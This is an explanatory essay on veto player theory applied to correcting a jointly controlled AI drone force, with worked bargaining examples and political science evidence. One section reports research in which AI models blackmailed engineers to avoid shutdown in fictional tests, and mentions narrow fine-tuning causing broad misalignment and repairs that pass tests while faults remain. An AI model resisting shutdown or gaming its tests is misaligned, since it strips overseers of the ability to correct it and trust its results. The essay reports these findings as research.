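# Veto player theory and the difficulty of correcting an AI-operated force under several principals

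## What veto player theory says, and what it means to correct an AI force

Veto player theory is a political science theory about how hard it is to change a policy. Veto players are the people and bodies who must all agree before a change can happen. The theory predicts that change gets harder, or at least no easier, as more of them must agree and as their aims move further apart. George Tsebelis (1995) set it out in *Decision Making in Political Systems* to compare the capacity for policy change of very different governments (presidential and parliamentary, with one chamber or two, with two parties or many). Political scientists have since applied it to budgets, labor law, taxes and constitutional amendments.

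A similar problem could arise in an AI-operated force, meaning a military organization in which AI systems carry out much of the sensing, planning or use of weapons. Suppose a president, a legislature and an allied government share authority over such a force as its principals. If the force starts to behave in a way that some of them want changed, but any change requires all of them to agree, the behavior may persist simply because it is already there.

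Behavior is misaligned when it departs from what the principals intended when they authorized the force. Even then, they may not all agree to correct it, because the departure may suit one of them. For example, a force that patrols more aggressively than its principals agreed may have moved closer to what one of them wanted all along, which gives that principal a reason to refuse the correction.

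Tsebelis wrote about legislation, and no published work seems to apply his theory to an AI-operated force. The claims below about parliaments, presidents and courts come from him and other political scientists. The claims about AI forces are inferences from that work, and some are weaker than others.

### Winset, core and policy stability

Tsebelis defines a veto player as an individual or collective actor whose agreement is necessary to change policy. A collective actor, such as a chamber of parliament, agrees by majority vote. The status quo is the policy already in place.

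To analyse how hard the status quo is to change, he treats policies as points in a space. His example has two dimensions, the size of the defence budget and the size of the social security budget. For an AI force, the dimensions might be how far from the coast its patrol drones operate and how much evidence they need before they treat a vessel as hostile. Each veto player has an ideal point, the combination it likes best, and prefers points closer to it. The points a player prefers to the status quo therefore fill a circle centred on its ideal point, with the status quo on the edge. If several players must all agree, a proposal has to lie inside all their circles. The area where the circles overlap is called the winset of the status quo.

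Policy stability is the difficulty of making a significant change, and Tsebelis uses the size of the winset as a proxy for it. A large winset contains more proposals that could win, and more that would also satisfy some outside constraint. If the winset is small, any change will be small, and the players may not bother if making it is difficult or expensive. This seems especially relevant to AI forces, because retraining and retesting a fielded system takes time and money. Principals might therefore tolerate a slightly bad behavior even when all of them would prefer a slightly different one.

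When the winset is empty, no proposal can defeat the status quo, which then lies in the core. *Constitutional Rigidity Matters* (Tsebelis, 2021) defines a constitution's core as the outcomes that nobody can change "given the existing amendment rules and actors' preferences". The core can therefore grow or shrink when either the rules or the preferences change. In the simplest case, where individual players spread along one line must all agree, the core is the stretch between the two outermost ideal points. Moving the policy either way within that stretch makes the player at one end worse off.

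This applies to drift, a change in the force's behavior that no principal decided on. If drift moves the behavior outside the core, every principal wants it moved back at least part of the way. If the behavior ends up inside the core, it stays, because any correction makes at least one principal worse off. Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, makes nearly the same argument about courts. A court that interprets a statute can choose any reading within the area enclosed by the veto players' ideal points, and at least one veto player will refuse to overturn it. He uses this to explain how the US Supreme Court could lead on school desegregation, and how the European Court of Justice could advance European integration while legislation required member states to agree unanimously. Judges choose their rulings and may anticipate how the veto players will respond. Drift in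 an AI system need not involve any such choice, but a principal who prefers the new behavior will still refuse to undo it.

### Number, distance and cohesion

Adding a fourth veto player can shrink the winset or leave it unchanged but cannot enlarge it, because any alternative that all four players accept is also one that the original three accept. Tsebelis points out that with a single decision maker, policy follows that person's wishes as they change, and then follows the successor's. With three, one player can change position without changing policy, because the other two won't accept the alternatives that player now wants. A president who comes to regret how a shared force behaves may therefore be unable to change its behavior.

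The distance between players matters because players who want very different things have fewer alternatives they both prefer to the status quo. (The formal result covers only a player who moves further from another along the same line.) Tsebelis's example is the French government of 1981 to 1984, in which the Socialists governed with the Communists. The two parties could not agree on policy changes, and the Socialists had to get rid of the Communists before they could enact an austerity program.

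Cohesion is how similar the preferences of a collective veto player's members are. A legislature has no single ideal point, because different majorities can form around different proposals. Tsebelis borrows from social choice theory the idea of a "yolk", which is roughly the smallest circle that touches every line splitting the members in half. If the yolk has radius *r* and the status quo lies at distance *d* from its center, every alternative that a majority would accept lies within *d* + 2*r* of that center. The radius is zero for an individual and larger for a divided body, so a divided body has a wider region that might contain an acceptable alternative, and policy stability is lower. A legislature whose members think alike is therefore harder to move than one whose members disagree.

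The effect reverses when a body needs more than a simple majority. Tsebelis shows that greater cohesion then makes the winset larger, because the members whose votes complete the required majority hold positions closer to those of the rest. An alliance council that decides by a two-thirds majority would change its policy more easily when its members agree with one another.

Tsebelis (2002) states in *Veto Players* that many veto players with distant preferences are enough to produce stability, while a small number may or may not produce change. Even a commander with sole power to correct an AI force may leave it as it is, either because they are content with what it does or because they have not noticed that anything is wrong.

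The geometry also rests on strong assumptions. Ganghof's (2003) critical review of the literature, *Promises and Pitfalls of Veto Player Analysis*, identifies two of these, that players weigh every dimension equally and that they make no side payments. Without them, he argues, one could say almost nothing general about veto players, because even a large group could agree easily if its members cared about different things. Tsebelis leaves out deals in which a player gives way now in return for a promise on another issue, because such deals would make almost any outcome acceptable. The assumption of no side payments probably fits allied governments worst. One ally might accept stricter targeting rules in exchange for a longer patrol range, or for something unrelated to the force. Where principals have plenty to trade, the theory will tend to overstate how hard it is for them to agree on a change.

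### How to count veto players

Tsebelis gives a procedure with three steps:

1. List the institutions whose agreement the constitution requires, such as a president and two chambers.
2. Where the same parties always form the majority in an institution, replace the institution with those parties.
3. Remove every player that the others absorb.

An added veto player is absorbed, meaning it makes no difference, when its aims lie among those of the existing players. On a single line, this applies to anyone between the two outermost players. The reasoning also works in more dimensions. Everyone who prefers a proposal to the status quo is on the proposal's side of a line that crosses the midpoint between the two at right angles. If all the outer players are on that side, anyone positioned among them is there too, and so never refuses what the others accept. The 1995 article had a much narrower rule,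 which removed a player only if its position was identical to another's.

An allied government whose aims fall between those of the president and the legislature could therefore hold a full veto over an AI force without making it harder to correct. If its aims lay outside that range, its veto could block corrections that the other two would accept. This is why Tsebelis warns in his 2002 book that simply counting veto players can mislead.

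Absorption is easy to misjudge, though. In 1995 Tsebelis suggested that after the 1992 election the US president, House and Senate agreed closely enough, at least on some dimensions, to count as one player, and he pointed to early signs that deadlock had ended. Five years later he wrote that the three had been close but not identical in that period, and he used the distances between them to explain why President Clinton's health care plan had failed.

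The number of veto players also depends on the procedure. While François Mitterrand was president of France and his right-wing opponents held the parliamentary majority, they tried to pass measures as government ordinances, which needed his signature. When he refused to sign, they introduced the same measures in Parliament as ordinary laws, which he could not veto. Tsebelis (2025), in *An Institutional Approach to Constitutional Rigidity*, states the general rule for constitutional amendments: adding a required approval never shrinks the core, and adding an alternative procedure never enlarges it. For an AI force whose drones' targeting limits can be tightened by the ministry alone, letting an ally tighten them independently cannot make that change harder, while requiring the ally's approval as well cannot make it easier.

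Governments sometimes reduce the number of veto players on purpose. Tsebelis observes that the United States leaves interest rates to an independent central bank that decides by simple majority, because the normal legislative process has too many veto players to adjust them fast enough. If principals trusted a common body enough to give up their separate vetoes, they could likewise let it make urgent corrections to a force.

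### The advantage of making the offer

The winset contains every alternative that could replace the status quo. Which alternative wins depends on the agenda setter, the actor who makes the proposal that the others must accept or reject. The agenda setter can propose its favorite alternative in the winset, and the others will accept it as long as it leaves them slightly better off than the status quo. Tsebelis concludes from this that Congress has the upper hand over the president in US lawmaking, since Congress writes the bill and the president can only sign or veto it. *Veto Players* (2013), a chapter of the textbook *Formal Models of Domestic Politics*, likewise explains that the number of players and the divergence of their preferences indicate how likely change is, but that a more specific prediction requires knowing who proposes and who responds.

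The advantage shrinks as the winset shrinks. If nothing can beat the status quo, it makes no difference who drafts the proposal.

For an AI force, the agenda setter may well be whoever understands the system best. Principals who want a behavior fixed will have to ask what fixes are possible, and if a developer or technical office answers with a single package, that is in practice a take-it-or-leave-it offer. The developer or office could gain this influence without having a veto.

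### What happens when nobody agrees

Tsebelis mostly writes "status quo", but in his 1995 article he says "default solution" is more appropriate. The default is what happens if the players reach no agreement, and it is usually the status quo. In his 2002 book, Tsebelis cites a study of 541 bills in eighteen Western European countries between 1981 and 1991, in which 73 percent went to a final vote against the status quo. In other cases, the rules or a separate vote set the default.

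For AI forces, the distinction could decide whether misaligned behavior continues. If a force needs new funding or a new mandate every year, deadlock ends both the force and its misaligned behavior, but if its authorization has no end date, both continue. The default could also change on its own, a possibility with no close parallel in legislation. A statute's text stays the same after a failed vote, but an AI system that keeps learning in the field or receives automatic updates may start to behave differently, so a failure to agree could mean further drift.

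Policy stability is not bad in itself. Tsebelis holds that whether people want stability or change depends on whether they like the status quo. A veto that blocks the correction of a misaligned behavior would also stop one principal from removing a safeguard or turning the force against the other principals. Anyone designing shared control has to guess whether uncorrected misalignment or abuse by one principal is more likely, before knowing how the force will behave.

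### Three ways to correct an AI force

Correction can mean at least three different things, and different actors may hold the power over each.

Retraining alters the model's internal parameters through further training. It requires access to the model, suitable data and a lot of computing equipment, followed by new tests. A developer with sole control of the model can refuse to retrain it, but a ministry with its own copy and enough skilled staff may be able to do so alone.

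Reconfiguring changes the settings and rules around the model but not the model itself: where drones may fly, which targets they may select, when they must wait for a person's approval, and what the safety filters block. A commander might change a patrol area within the hour. Changing the rules on the use of force would more likely require the ministry's agreement, and an ally might attach conditions to anything launched from its territory. The developer can also hold part of this power. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War*, a statement about its 2026 deal with the Pentagon, the company retains "full discretion over our safety stack", meaning the safeguards it runs around its models. It provides the models only through the cloud and keeps its own security-cleared staff involved. Under terms like these, a ministry would need the developer to loosen or tighten a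 filter.

Withdrawing a system means taking it out of service. A commander can ground a unit, a minister can cancel a program, and a legislature can refuse to pay for it. An ally can take home whatever it contributed. A developer that supplies the system through the cloud could cut off access if its contract allows.

The number of veto players within the same force can therefore depend on the kind of correction. An allied government might be one of several veto players over retraining but still be free to withdraw its own drones at any time. Tsebelis found similar variation in Germany, where the upper chamber could veto laws that concerned federalism but not other laws.

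The kinds of correction also differ in how far they move the force from its present behavior. A principal who finds the drones somewhat too aggressive might accept a tighter setting but prefer the flawed force to no force. If retraining is impossible and reconfiguring does not fix the fault, the only proposal left may be withdrawal, which principals who all want some change could still vote down. The obstacle is then partly technical, because nobody can build the alternatives that every principal would accept.

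### Veto players and subordinates

Engineers test a correction, lawyers review it and officers sign forms before it takes effect, but most of these people are not veto players. Tsebelis counts an institution only if it has formal veto power, and he leaves out the upper chambers of Britain and Austria because the lower chamber can ultimately overrule them. Similarly, he counts courts that rule on the constitution but not courts that interpret ordinary statutes, because the legislature can rewrite a statute.

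A reviewer of an AI force is a veto player only if the reviewer's objection can stop a correction that everyone above the reviewer wants. If the correction would proceed anyway, the reviewer is a subordinate, however senior and however often the advice prevails. Without this test, the theory is too easy to confirm, because after any failed correction somebody could claim that some office must have blocked it. Ganghof describes a study of pension reform in which the British government made concessions although it appeared to face no veto player, and the researcher kept the veto player explanation by splitting the executive into separate players. He also warns that analysts usually infer what players want from the same behavior they are trying to explain.

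Formal rank does not always determine who is a veto player. Tsebelis accepts that individuals in sensitive positions sometimes act as veto players in practice. One example he gives is a chair of the Senate Armed Services Committee who blocked both President George H. W. Bush's nomination of John Tower and President Clinton's policy on gay people in the military. He also lists the army as a possible veto player in some societies. An AI-operated force that could prevent its own retraining would be a veto player for the same reason, but divided principals are a problem even if the force is perfectly obedient.

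An actor without a veto can sometimes block a change by delaying it. In his 2000 paper, Tsebelis reports from earlier work with Jeannette Money that the House of Lords, which has no veto, could kill bills by holding them up until an election. He concedes that his framework does not capture this. Similarly, a testing office that can hold an update for three months has no formal veto, but it can keep the update out of a war that lasts two months.

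Shared control can give a subordinate office an effective veto. A minister can overrule an office that answers only to that minister, but if the office answers to three governments, all three must agree to overrule it. If they disagree about a correction, they will probably disagree about overruling the office as well. Tsebelis argues that having many veto players gives bureaucrats room to play their principals off against one another, though he adds that not every bureaucrat will do so. In an AI force, the reviewers who report jointly to all the principals may therefore be the most important to count as veto players.

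## A worked example: three principals and one AI force

Suppose three principals, A, B and C, share authority over a fleet of armed patrol drones, and a single number from 0 to 10 describes how ready the fleet is to engage. At 0 the drones never fire, and at 10 they fire on any vessel their software cannot identify as friendly. A wants a readiness of 3, B wants 5 and C wants 8, and each prefers levels closer to the one it wants. Any change needs the agreement of all three. Without it, the fleet keeps operating as it does now.

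The numbers are invented. A real force would have many settings, but one is enough to show the main results. A principal's loss is the distance between the fleet's readiness and that principal's aim. At a readiness of 4, for example, A and B each lose 1 and C loses 4.

### Why drift from 4 to 7 cannot be reversed

The principals deploy the fleet at a readiness of 4. Over the next year, automatic updates make the drones quicker to treat a vessel as hostile, and readiness drifts to 7. A's loss rises from 1 to 4 and B's from 1 to 2, so both want the old behavior back. C's loss falls from 4 to 1. C will refuse any reduction, because every step down from 7 takes the fleet further from C's ideal of 8.

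If C had proposed moving from 4 to 7, A and B would both have refused. The drift produced that change without a vote, and C can now block its reversal because that would require unanimity.

The same is true of every default in the core, which here runs from 3 to 8. The fleet could drift anywhere in that range, in one jump or in many small steps, and no correction would pass. The farther apart the outer principals are, the more room the fleet has to drift. If A wanted 4 and C wanted 6, the core would be only 2 points wide, and the principals could bring a fleet that had drifted to 7 as far back as 5.

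*The Cherry-Picking Trap* (2026) and *How to Agree Without Agreeing* (2026) both extend simple veto models, and the second covers repeated proposals. In its model, if A and B raise the same proposal every month and a veto is worth more to C than giving way, no strategy of theirs can make C give way forever, because C can secure the value of its veto in every round. A and B can do better if the agenda changes. A patient party may then hold back its veto even when the veto is worth up to twice as much to it as giving way, because it will want the others to hold back theirs on later issues. C might therefore accept a readiness of 6 if it soon needed A and B to agree to a longer patrol range.

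### A larger error is easier to correct

Now suppose the fleet drifts to a readiness of 10. This is too aggressive even for C, so all three want it lower. C loses 2 at 10 and would also lose 2 at 6, so it accepts anything in between. A and B would accept any reduction. The proposals that can pass therefore lie between 6 and 10.

| Default | A accepts | B accepts | C accepts | What can pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
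| 1 | 1 to 5 | 1 to 9 | 1 to 10 | 1 to 5 |
| 4 | 2 to 4 | 4 to 6 | 4 to 10 | nothing |
| 7 | 0 to 7 | 3 to 7 | 7 to 9 | nothing |
| 9 | 0 to 9 | 1 to 9 | 7 to 9 | 7 to 9 |
| 10 | 0 to 10 | 0 to 10 | 6 to 10 | 6 to 10 |

Each range excludes its end points because a principal who gains nothing from a change has no reason to agree to it.

The fleet's final position between 6 and 10 depends on who makes the offer. If A does, it proposes a little more than 6, and C accepts because this is slightly better for it than 10. A's loss falls from 7 to about 3, while C gains almost nothing. If C made the offer instead, it would propose 8.

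C could also get 8 without drafting anything, if it could convince the others that it would refuse every other proposal. A would give in, because it loses 5 at a readiness of 8 and 7 at 10. Miller's *Executive Veto Power and Constitutional Design* (2017) shows that a credible veto threat transfers the first mover's advantage to the player with the veto, though he adds that it is unclear how a president could make such a threat fully credible. When neither side can force the other to take or leave a single offer, he expects several rounds of bargaining to produce a compromise, which here would be between 6 and 8.

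If A gets its 6, the fleet again becomes stuck, because 6 is in the range from 3 to 8. The fleet is still 2 points more aggressive than when the principals deployed it.

More generally, if readiness has drifted to a point *d* above 8, the proposals that can pass run from 16 − *d* to *d*. The principals can bring readiness down only to 7.5 from 8.5, to 7 from 9, and to 6 from 10. The hardest drift to correct is a moderate one that still suits one of the principals. If A makes the offers, a fleet that drifts only to 7 stays at 7, while a fleet that drifts to 10 ends up at about 6. A is therefore better off after the worse malfunction, leaving aside the harm done in the meantime.

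All of this assumes that the principals know what the others will accept. Miller also considers the case where each side simply asks for what it wants. A would then propose 3, and C would refuse because its loss would rise from 2 to 5. The fleet would stay at 10, even though all three would have preferred 7.

Retraining adds a different kind of uncertainty, because a principal may not know how the new model will behave. *The Cherry-Picking Trap* studies veto bargaining in which the veto player may be unable to evaluate the proposal. Suppose engineers offer to retrain the fleet, and C thinks the new model is equally likely to have a readiness of 7 or 4. C would lose 1 in the first case and 4 in the second, an average of 2.5. It loses only 2 at the current readiness of 10, so it keeps a fleet that it considers too aggressive. Testing the new model before the vote could change C's decision,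 if C trusted the tests.

### Adding a principal or taking a vote

B's veto makes no difference to any correction in this example. When the fleet is at 10, B accepts every move that C accepts. When it is at 7, C refuses the correction whatever B does. A and C therefore absorb B, and the stuck range runs from 3 to 8 with or without B's veto. C's veto matters a great deal, because without it A and B could move a fleet at 7 to anywhere between 3 and 7.

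A fourth principal, D, joins and wants a readiness of 9.5. From a default of 10, D accepts only proposals between 9 and 10. The possible correction shrinks from about 4 points to about 1, so the best A can obtain is roughly 9. The stuck range grows and now runs from 3 to 9.5. If D had wanted 6, A and C would have absorbed D as well.

The original three could also drop unanimity and decide by a vote of two out of three. A and B both prefer any readiness between 3 and 7 to 7 itself, so they can return the fleet to 4. But if any principal may propose amendments, the fleet should end up at 5, B's aim, because a majority prefers it to every alternative. Miller uses this result, Duncan Black's median voter theorem, to represent a legislature by its middle member.

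Majority rule therefore has a drawback for A. Under unanimity, A could hold the fleet at 4 as long as the fleet did not drift, but under majority rule B and C can raise it to 5 whenever they like. A has to decide whether it fears drift more than being outvoted by B and C.

With more than one setting to decide, a majority may not settle on anything. *Dynamic Bargaining and External Stability with Veto Players* (Anesi and Duggan, 2015) gives an example with three players and three alternatives, in which two players always want to move from the current alternative to the next. The group changes policy with a probability of two in three each period and cycles through the alternatives forever. If at least one player has a veto, the process eventually reaches an alternative that the group never leaves. For an AI force, endless cycling would mean repeated retraining and retesting, and commanders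 would have trouble predicting the force's behavior in a given month, so some principals might reasonably prefer a mediocre setting that doesn't change.

### Freedom for the people who run the force

The argument about courts applies directly to the range from 3 to 8, which Tsebelis calls the Pareto set of the veto players. A tribunal that interpreted the fleet's rules of engagement could choose a reading equivalent to any point from 3 to 8, and the principals could not agree to overrule it.

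Tsebelis credits the similar point about bureaucrats to Hammond and Knott's *Who Controls the Bureaucracy?* (1996). He also cites some evidence for both claims. The European Court of Justice became less active after member states moved from unanimity to qualified majority voting, and Germany's central bank became more independent when opposing majorities controlled the two chambers of parliament.

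An agency that ran the drone fleet could raise readiness from 4 to 7 on its own initiative, and the result would be the same as if the software had drifted there. However, an agency that wanted 10 would do better to stop at 8, because going further would allow A to propose 6. Software drift, by contrast, may overshoot the range, in which case the principals can at least undo part of it.

Judges and officials do not always use this freedom, so Tsebelis expects their decisions to be more independent on average but also more varied. Likewise, divided principals make a force's drift harder to undo without causing it.

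The principals can partly protect themselves in advance. Tsebelis notes that when several veto players write a law, they try to preserve the current balance between them by binding the bureaucracy with detailed procedures, although the law will stay vague if they disagree about the procedures too. For the drone fleet, the most useful procedure would probably change the default. The principals could agree at the start that whenever tests show readiness has moved by more than half a point, the operators must restore the last approved version. The fleet would then return from 7 to 4 without a vote, and C would need A and B to agree to keep the more aggressive behavior. This rule requires a measure of readiness that all three accept and someone who can apply the rule without asking them again.

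### A fault that everyone dislikes

So far C has gained from the drift, at least up to a point. This is a problem for the argument about misaligned behavior, because many faults would benefit none of the principals. Suppose the drones sometimes keep chasing a vessel for several minutes after being ordered to return. The fault makes each principal worse off by *k*, measured in the same units as readiness. If engineers can remove it without changing readiness, all three gain *k* and none has a reason to refuse. The correction should pass with three principals or with thirty, as long as *k* is larger than each principal's share of the cost of making it.

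A shared fault may even help A reverse the drift. At a readiness of 7 and with a *k* of 3, C loses 4, 1 from readiness and 3 from the fault. A could offer to remove the fault and lower readiness to slightly more than 4, and C would accept. Miller describes Congress using this tactic on presidents by putting provisions a president dislikes into the same bill as provisions the president badly wants. An item veto, the power to reject parts of a bill, removes much of Congress's advantage. If C could likewise accept the repair and reject the new readiness, A would lose its leverage. The tactic can also fail if A holds out for the package while C waits for the repair alone, in which case the drones keep ignoring orders to return until A or C gives in.

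Several vetoes are therefore not enough to keep a misaligned behavior in place when everyone recognizes and dislikes it and the fix is clean. For the behavior to persist, one of those conditions has to fail, which could happen in at least three ways.

### The principals dispute whether it is a fault

Suppose the drones start firing warning shots at vessels that have switched off their transponders. A thinks the software is mistaking broken equipment for hostile intent. C thinks it has picked up a real pattern that human analysts missed. Neither wants a fleet that fires at harmless boats, but they disagree about whether this fleet is doing so.

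If the behavior is a fault, each principal loses 3 unless the force is retrained. Retraining loses each of them 1, in money and in time out of service. C will agree to retrain only if it thinks the chance of a fault is greater than one in three. A may be nearly certain there is a fault, but if C puts the chance at one in five, the force will not be retrained.

C's doubts may also be a pretext. If C wanted a more aggressive fleet all along, it has a motive to describe a malfunction as good judgment, and the other principals cannot easily tell whether it is sincere. The principals could agree before deployment on what test result would prove a fault, which seems more promising than arguing afterwards, when each already knows which answer suits it.

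This kind of dispute is probably the most likely of the three, although that is a guess. It requires only ambiguous evidence and principals with different aims, not an unusual technical problem.

### The fix changes something else

A fix can also remove a fault that all three acknowledge but have a side effect that one dislikes. Suppose the fleet's readiness is at 6 when the engineers find the fault in how the drones obey orders to return. The only retraining that works also makes the drones more cautious in general and moves readiness to 4.

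C's loss is 2 + *k* before the fix and 4 afterwards, so C accepts only if *k* exceeds 2. A gains from both the repair and the lower readiness. B is 1 point from its aim either way, so it gains only *k*. If *k* is 1.5, A would gain 3.5, B would gain 1.5 and C would lose 0.5. C therefore vetoes the fix, although the group would gain 4.5 overall.

As long as readiness starts and ends between 3 and 8, lowering it hurts C and raising it hurts A, in either case by exactly the size of the shift. A bundled fix passes only if the fault harms that principal more than the shift does. A single principal would often be less demanding. If B alone controlled a fleet at 7, it would welcome a repair that also reduced readiness to 5.

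The principals could get around this problem in two ways. A could compensate C, since A gains seven times as much as C loses. Or the engineers could retrain the model and then change a setting, such as the confidence the software needs before it classes a vessel as hostile, to return readiness to 6. The principals would have to agree to both changes together, because if they approve the retraining first and promise to restore readiness later, the new default is 4 and A can refuse to honor the promise. Bundling therefore matters most for side effects that no setting can undo, or that nobody measures until the new model is deployed.

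### How often does retraining have side effects?

Research on language models gives some reason to expect bundled fixes. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on one narrow task, writing insecure code without telling the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the retrained model gave harmful answers about a fifth of the time, while the original model gave none. The training data were deliberately bad, so a well-meant repair might be safer, but the experiment shows that training on a narrow task can change a model's behavior broadly.

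Training can also do too little. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied how to stop Anthropic's Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing engineers to avoid being shut down. A fielded system that avoided shutdown this way would be another veto player. Training the models on scenarios like those in the test suppressed the behavior there but did not reduce misalignment in separate audits, according to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a summary of recent papers. Other methods carried over better. When Kutasov and colleagues trained a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, its own misbehavior on one such test fell to about zero.

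When principals share a force, a repair that works only in the test could be worse than one that visibly fails. All three would vote for it and the drones would pass the test, but the fault would remain. When A later complained that the drones were still ignoring orders, C could use the test result to dispute a fault that was acknowledged before the repair.

Some evidence suggests that side effects may be small. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* examined midtraining, a stage before a model's final training. Documents about misaligned AI made the model less aligned in situations similar to those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after later reasoning training and did not carry over to more realistic tests of chat and agent behavior. Documents about well-aligned AI made no substantial difference on those tests either. If this holds more widely, some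 side effects and some repairs will fade with the next update.

Developers may also find ways to make one change without causing others. Anthropic has described a method that confines potentially dangerous knowledge to modules of a language model that operators can switch on or off. A fault in one such module could be fixed with less effect on the rest of the model. It is less clear that a general tendency, such as readiness to fire, could be isolated in the same way.

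Bundled fixes are therefore likely to be fairly common when the correction requires retraining, and much rarer when it only changes settings. Adding a no-fly zone around a harbor, for example, affects little else. But none of these studies tested a military system or measured anything like readiness to engage. The example depends on whether the side effect is larger than *k*, and there is no good evidence on how often it would be.

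### Today's fix becomes tomorrow's default

A fix can fail even when it is clean and all three principals want it now, because they expect to disagree about it later. Suppose the fleet is at 7 when its drones fire on a fishing boat. Public anger follows, and C's aim falls from 8 to 5. Moving the fleet from 7 to 5 would now reduce every principal's loss by 2.

C expects the anger to pass and its aim to return to 8 in the next period. It would then lose 3 at a readiness of 5 but only 1 at 7, so the fix would leave it 2 worse off in every later period. C could not restore the old setting, because B wants exactly 5 and would veto the change. If C looks ahead two periods after the incident, accepting the fix would gain it 2 now and lose it 4 later, so it vetoes the fix even though it agrees that the fleet is currently too aggressive.

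C accepts the fix if it has a sunset clause. If the fix lasts only as long as the incident and the fleet then goes back to 7, C gains 2 and loses nothing. A and B would prefer a permanent fix, but a temporary one is better for them than none.

The result depends on how much C cares about the future. With only one later period it would break even. If C gives each period a fraction *w* of the weight of the one before, then with two later periods it vetoes when *w* + *w*² is greater than 1, or *w* is above about 0.62. If the later periods go on forever, it vetoes when *w* is above one half. A government that expects to lose office next year might accept a fix that a more secure one would refuse.

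The mechanism comes from *Dynamic collective choice with endogenous status quo* (Dziuda and Loeper, 2016), which models players whose preferences change over time and whose latest agreement stays in force until they make another. The working-paper version (Dziuda and Loeper, 2011) illustrates the mechanism with public spending. In a recession everyone may favor higher spending, but fiscal conservatives hesitate because they expect others to block a return to lower spending once the economy recovers. In good times the other side resists cuts for the same reason.

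In their basic model, two players choose between two policies in each period and must both agree to a change. Each player votes for the policy it would favor when the two disagree, unless the other policy is much better at the moment. If I expect you to block changes more often, I expect the default to last longer, so I have more reason to defend a default that suits me, which gives you more reason to do the same. In one numerical example, the players' actual preferences conflict in 34 percent of periods, but they vote against each other in 77 percent. The 2016 article proves that players who are patient enough can reach complete gridlock even when their preferences are almost identical.

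That last result goes beyond the veto player theory of the earlier examples, in which principals with nearly identical aims would leave a force very little room to drift. Here, close allies could still fail to correct a force because each fears being stuck with the correction. But complete gridlock is an extreme case, and real governments can make side deals that the model leaves out.

*Gridlock and Inefficient Policy Instruments* (2018) lists three conditions behind this behavior: several players must consent to a change, each period's policy becomes the default for the next, and shocks change what the players want. A jointly controlled military force could easily meet all three. *Dynamic Pivotal Politics* (Dziuda and Loeper, 2018) finds that the effect is stronger when an institution requires more consensus and when its environment is more volatile. Few policy environments are more volatile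 than a war, so the principals may be most reluctant to accept permanent corrections when they most need quick ones.

### Rules that make temporary fixes possible

Dziuda and Loeper recommend sunset clauses, because a default that does not depend on the last agreement gives players no reason to vote strategically. If a correction to the drone fleet had a sunset clause, operators would have to keep the old version of the model so that they could restore it, and restoring it would bring back the behavior that A and B objected to. C is willing to accept a correction that expires, but if the force's own authorization expired instead, C would be under pressure to accept a lasting correction.

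The principals could instead tie readiness to conditions, for instance setting it at 5 while an inquiry into a shooting is open and at 7 otherwise. Dziuda and Loeper suggest something similar for public policy, citing pensions and benefits that adjust automatically to inflation or life expectancy. They also expect such rules to be hard to set up, because players who want different policies will want different defaults. A would want the fleet to revert to 4 when a fix expires, and C would want 7.

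A crude measure may be easier to agree on than a good one. *Gridlock and Inefficient Policy Instruments* argues that having an inefficient instrument available can leave all the policymakers better off. Grounding the whole fleet during the incident might be an instrument of this kind. Nobody wants the drones grounded for good, so C need not fear that the grounding will become permanent, though A might demand lower readiness before agreeing to let them fly again.

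A rule that sounds safe could backfire. The principals might let any two of them make the fleet more cautious but require all three to agree to make it more aggressive. Dziuda and Loeper analyze a rule of this form with three players, in which a simple majority can adopt one policy but only a unanimous vote can abandon it. In one numerical example, the policy this rule disfavors is in force 69 percent of the time under ordinary majority rule. Under the biased rule, that share would fall to 55 percent if the players voted only on their current preferences. When they look ahead, it rises to 99.96 percent, because the middle player stops voting for a policy that it may never be able to leave. In the drone fleet, that player is B. It might want a readiness of 3 for a month after a shooting, but would know that A could then keep the fleet at 3 for as long as A liked.

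## How well the theory predicts: labor laws, American statutes and civil wars

Unlike the principals of the drone fleet, real politicians may not follow the theory's assumptions exactly. Political scientists have mostly tested the theory by counting laws. If it is right, governments whose members want very different things should pass fewer important laws.

### Labor laws in Western Europe

The best-known test is by Tsebelis (1999), in *Veto Players and Law Production in Parliamentary Democracies*. He studied laws and government decrees on working time and working conditions in fifteen West European countries from 1981 to 1991. He identified them from the International Labour Organization's NATLEX database and Roger Blanpain's encyclopedia of labor law. For each government, he measured the distance between its leftmost and rightmost parties, using experts' ratings of parties on a general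 left–right scale. Under the theory, the number of parties should not matter, because parties between those two add no further constraint on changing the law.

As Tsebelis predicted, governments whose parties were further apart ideologically passed fewer significant laws. Governments passed more such laws the longer they lasted and the more they differed ideologically from their predecessors.

The effect of distance was small. Ganghof reports that the most divided government passed, on average, about one labor law fewer than a single-party government. The relationship is also not statistically significant without four governments, in Belgium, Sweden, Greece and the United Kingdom. Three of the four had lasted unusually long, which gave them more time to pass laws.

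Tsebelis had only 75 significant laws, or five per country. *Veto player theory and reform making in Western Europe* (Angelova, Bäck and colleagues, 2017) uses about 5,600 reforms in social, labor, economic and tax policy. They cover 13 countries from the mid-1980s to the mid-2000s and come mainly from more than 1,000 country reports by the Economist Intelligence Unit. The paper estimates party positions from election manifestos, which change over time, instead of using fixed ratings.

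Across all governments, they found no relationship between ideological distance and the number of reforms. They did find one in minimal winning cabinets, which are coalitions that would lose their majority if any party left. Among these, the predicted number of reforms was 5.6 a year lower for a very divided cabinet (95th percentile of distance) than for a very united one (5th percentile), a difference of about 32 percent of the average.

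A minority government needs opposition votes as well as its own, and an oversized coalition can pass laws without at least one of its members. Tsebelis had nevertheless counted every governing party as a veto player, partly because ignoring a coalition partner is politically damaging. But in his 1999 data, too, the effect was statistically significant only for minimal winning cabinets.

If three governments must each sign before engineers may retrain an AI force's drones, the arrangement resembles a minimal winning cabinet. If two of them could legally go ahead but would rather not offend the third, it is closer to an oversized coalition, where the evidence for the theory is poor.

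Angelova and colleagues also found that governments introduced about a quarter more reforms in years when the economy shrank. A dramatic failure might similarly push the principals of an AI force to make changes. But a recession hurts nearly everyone, while drift may suit one of the principals.

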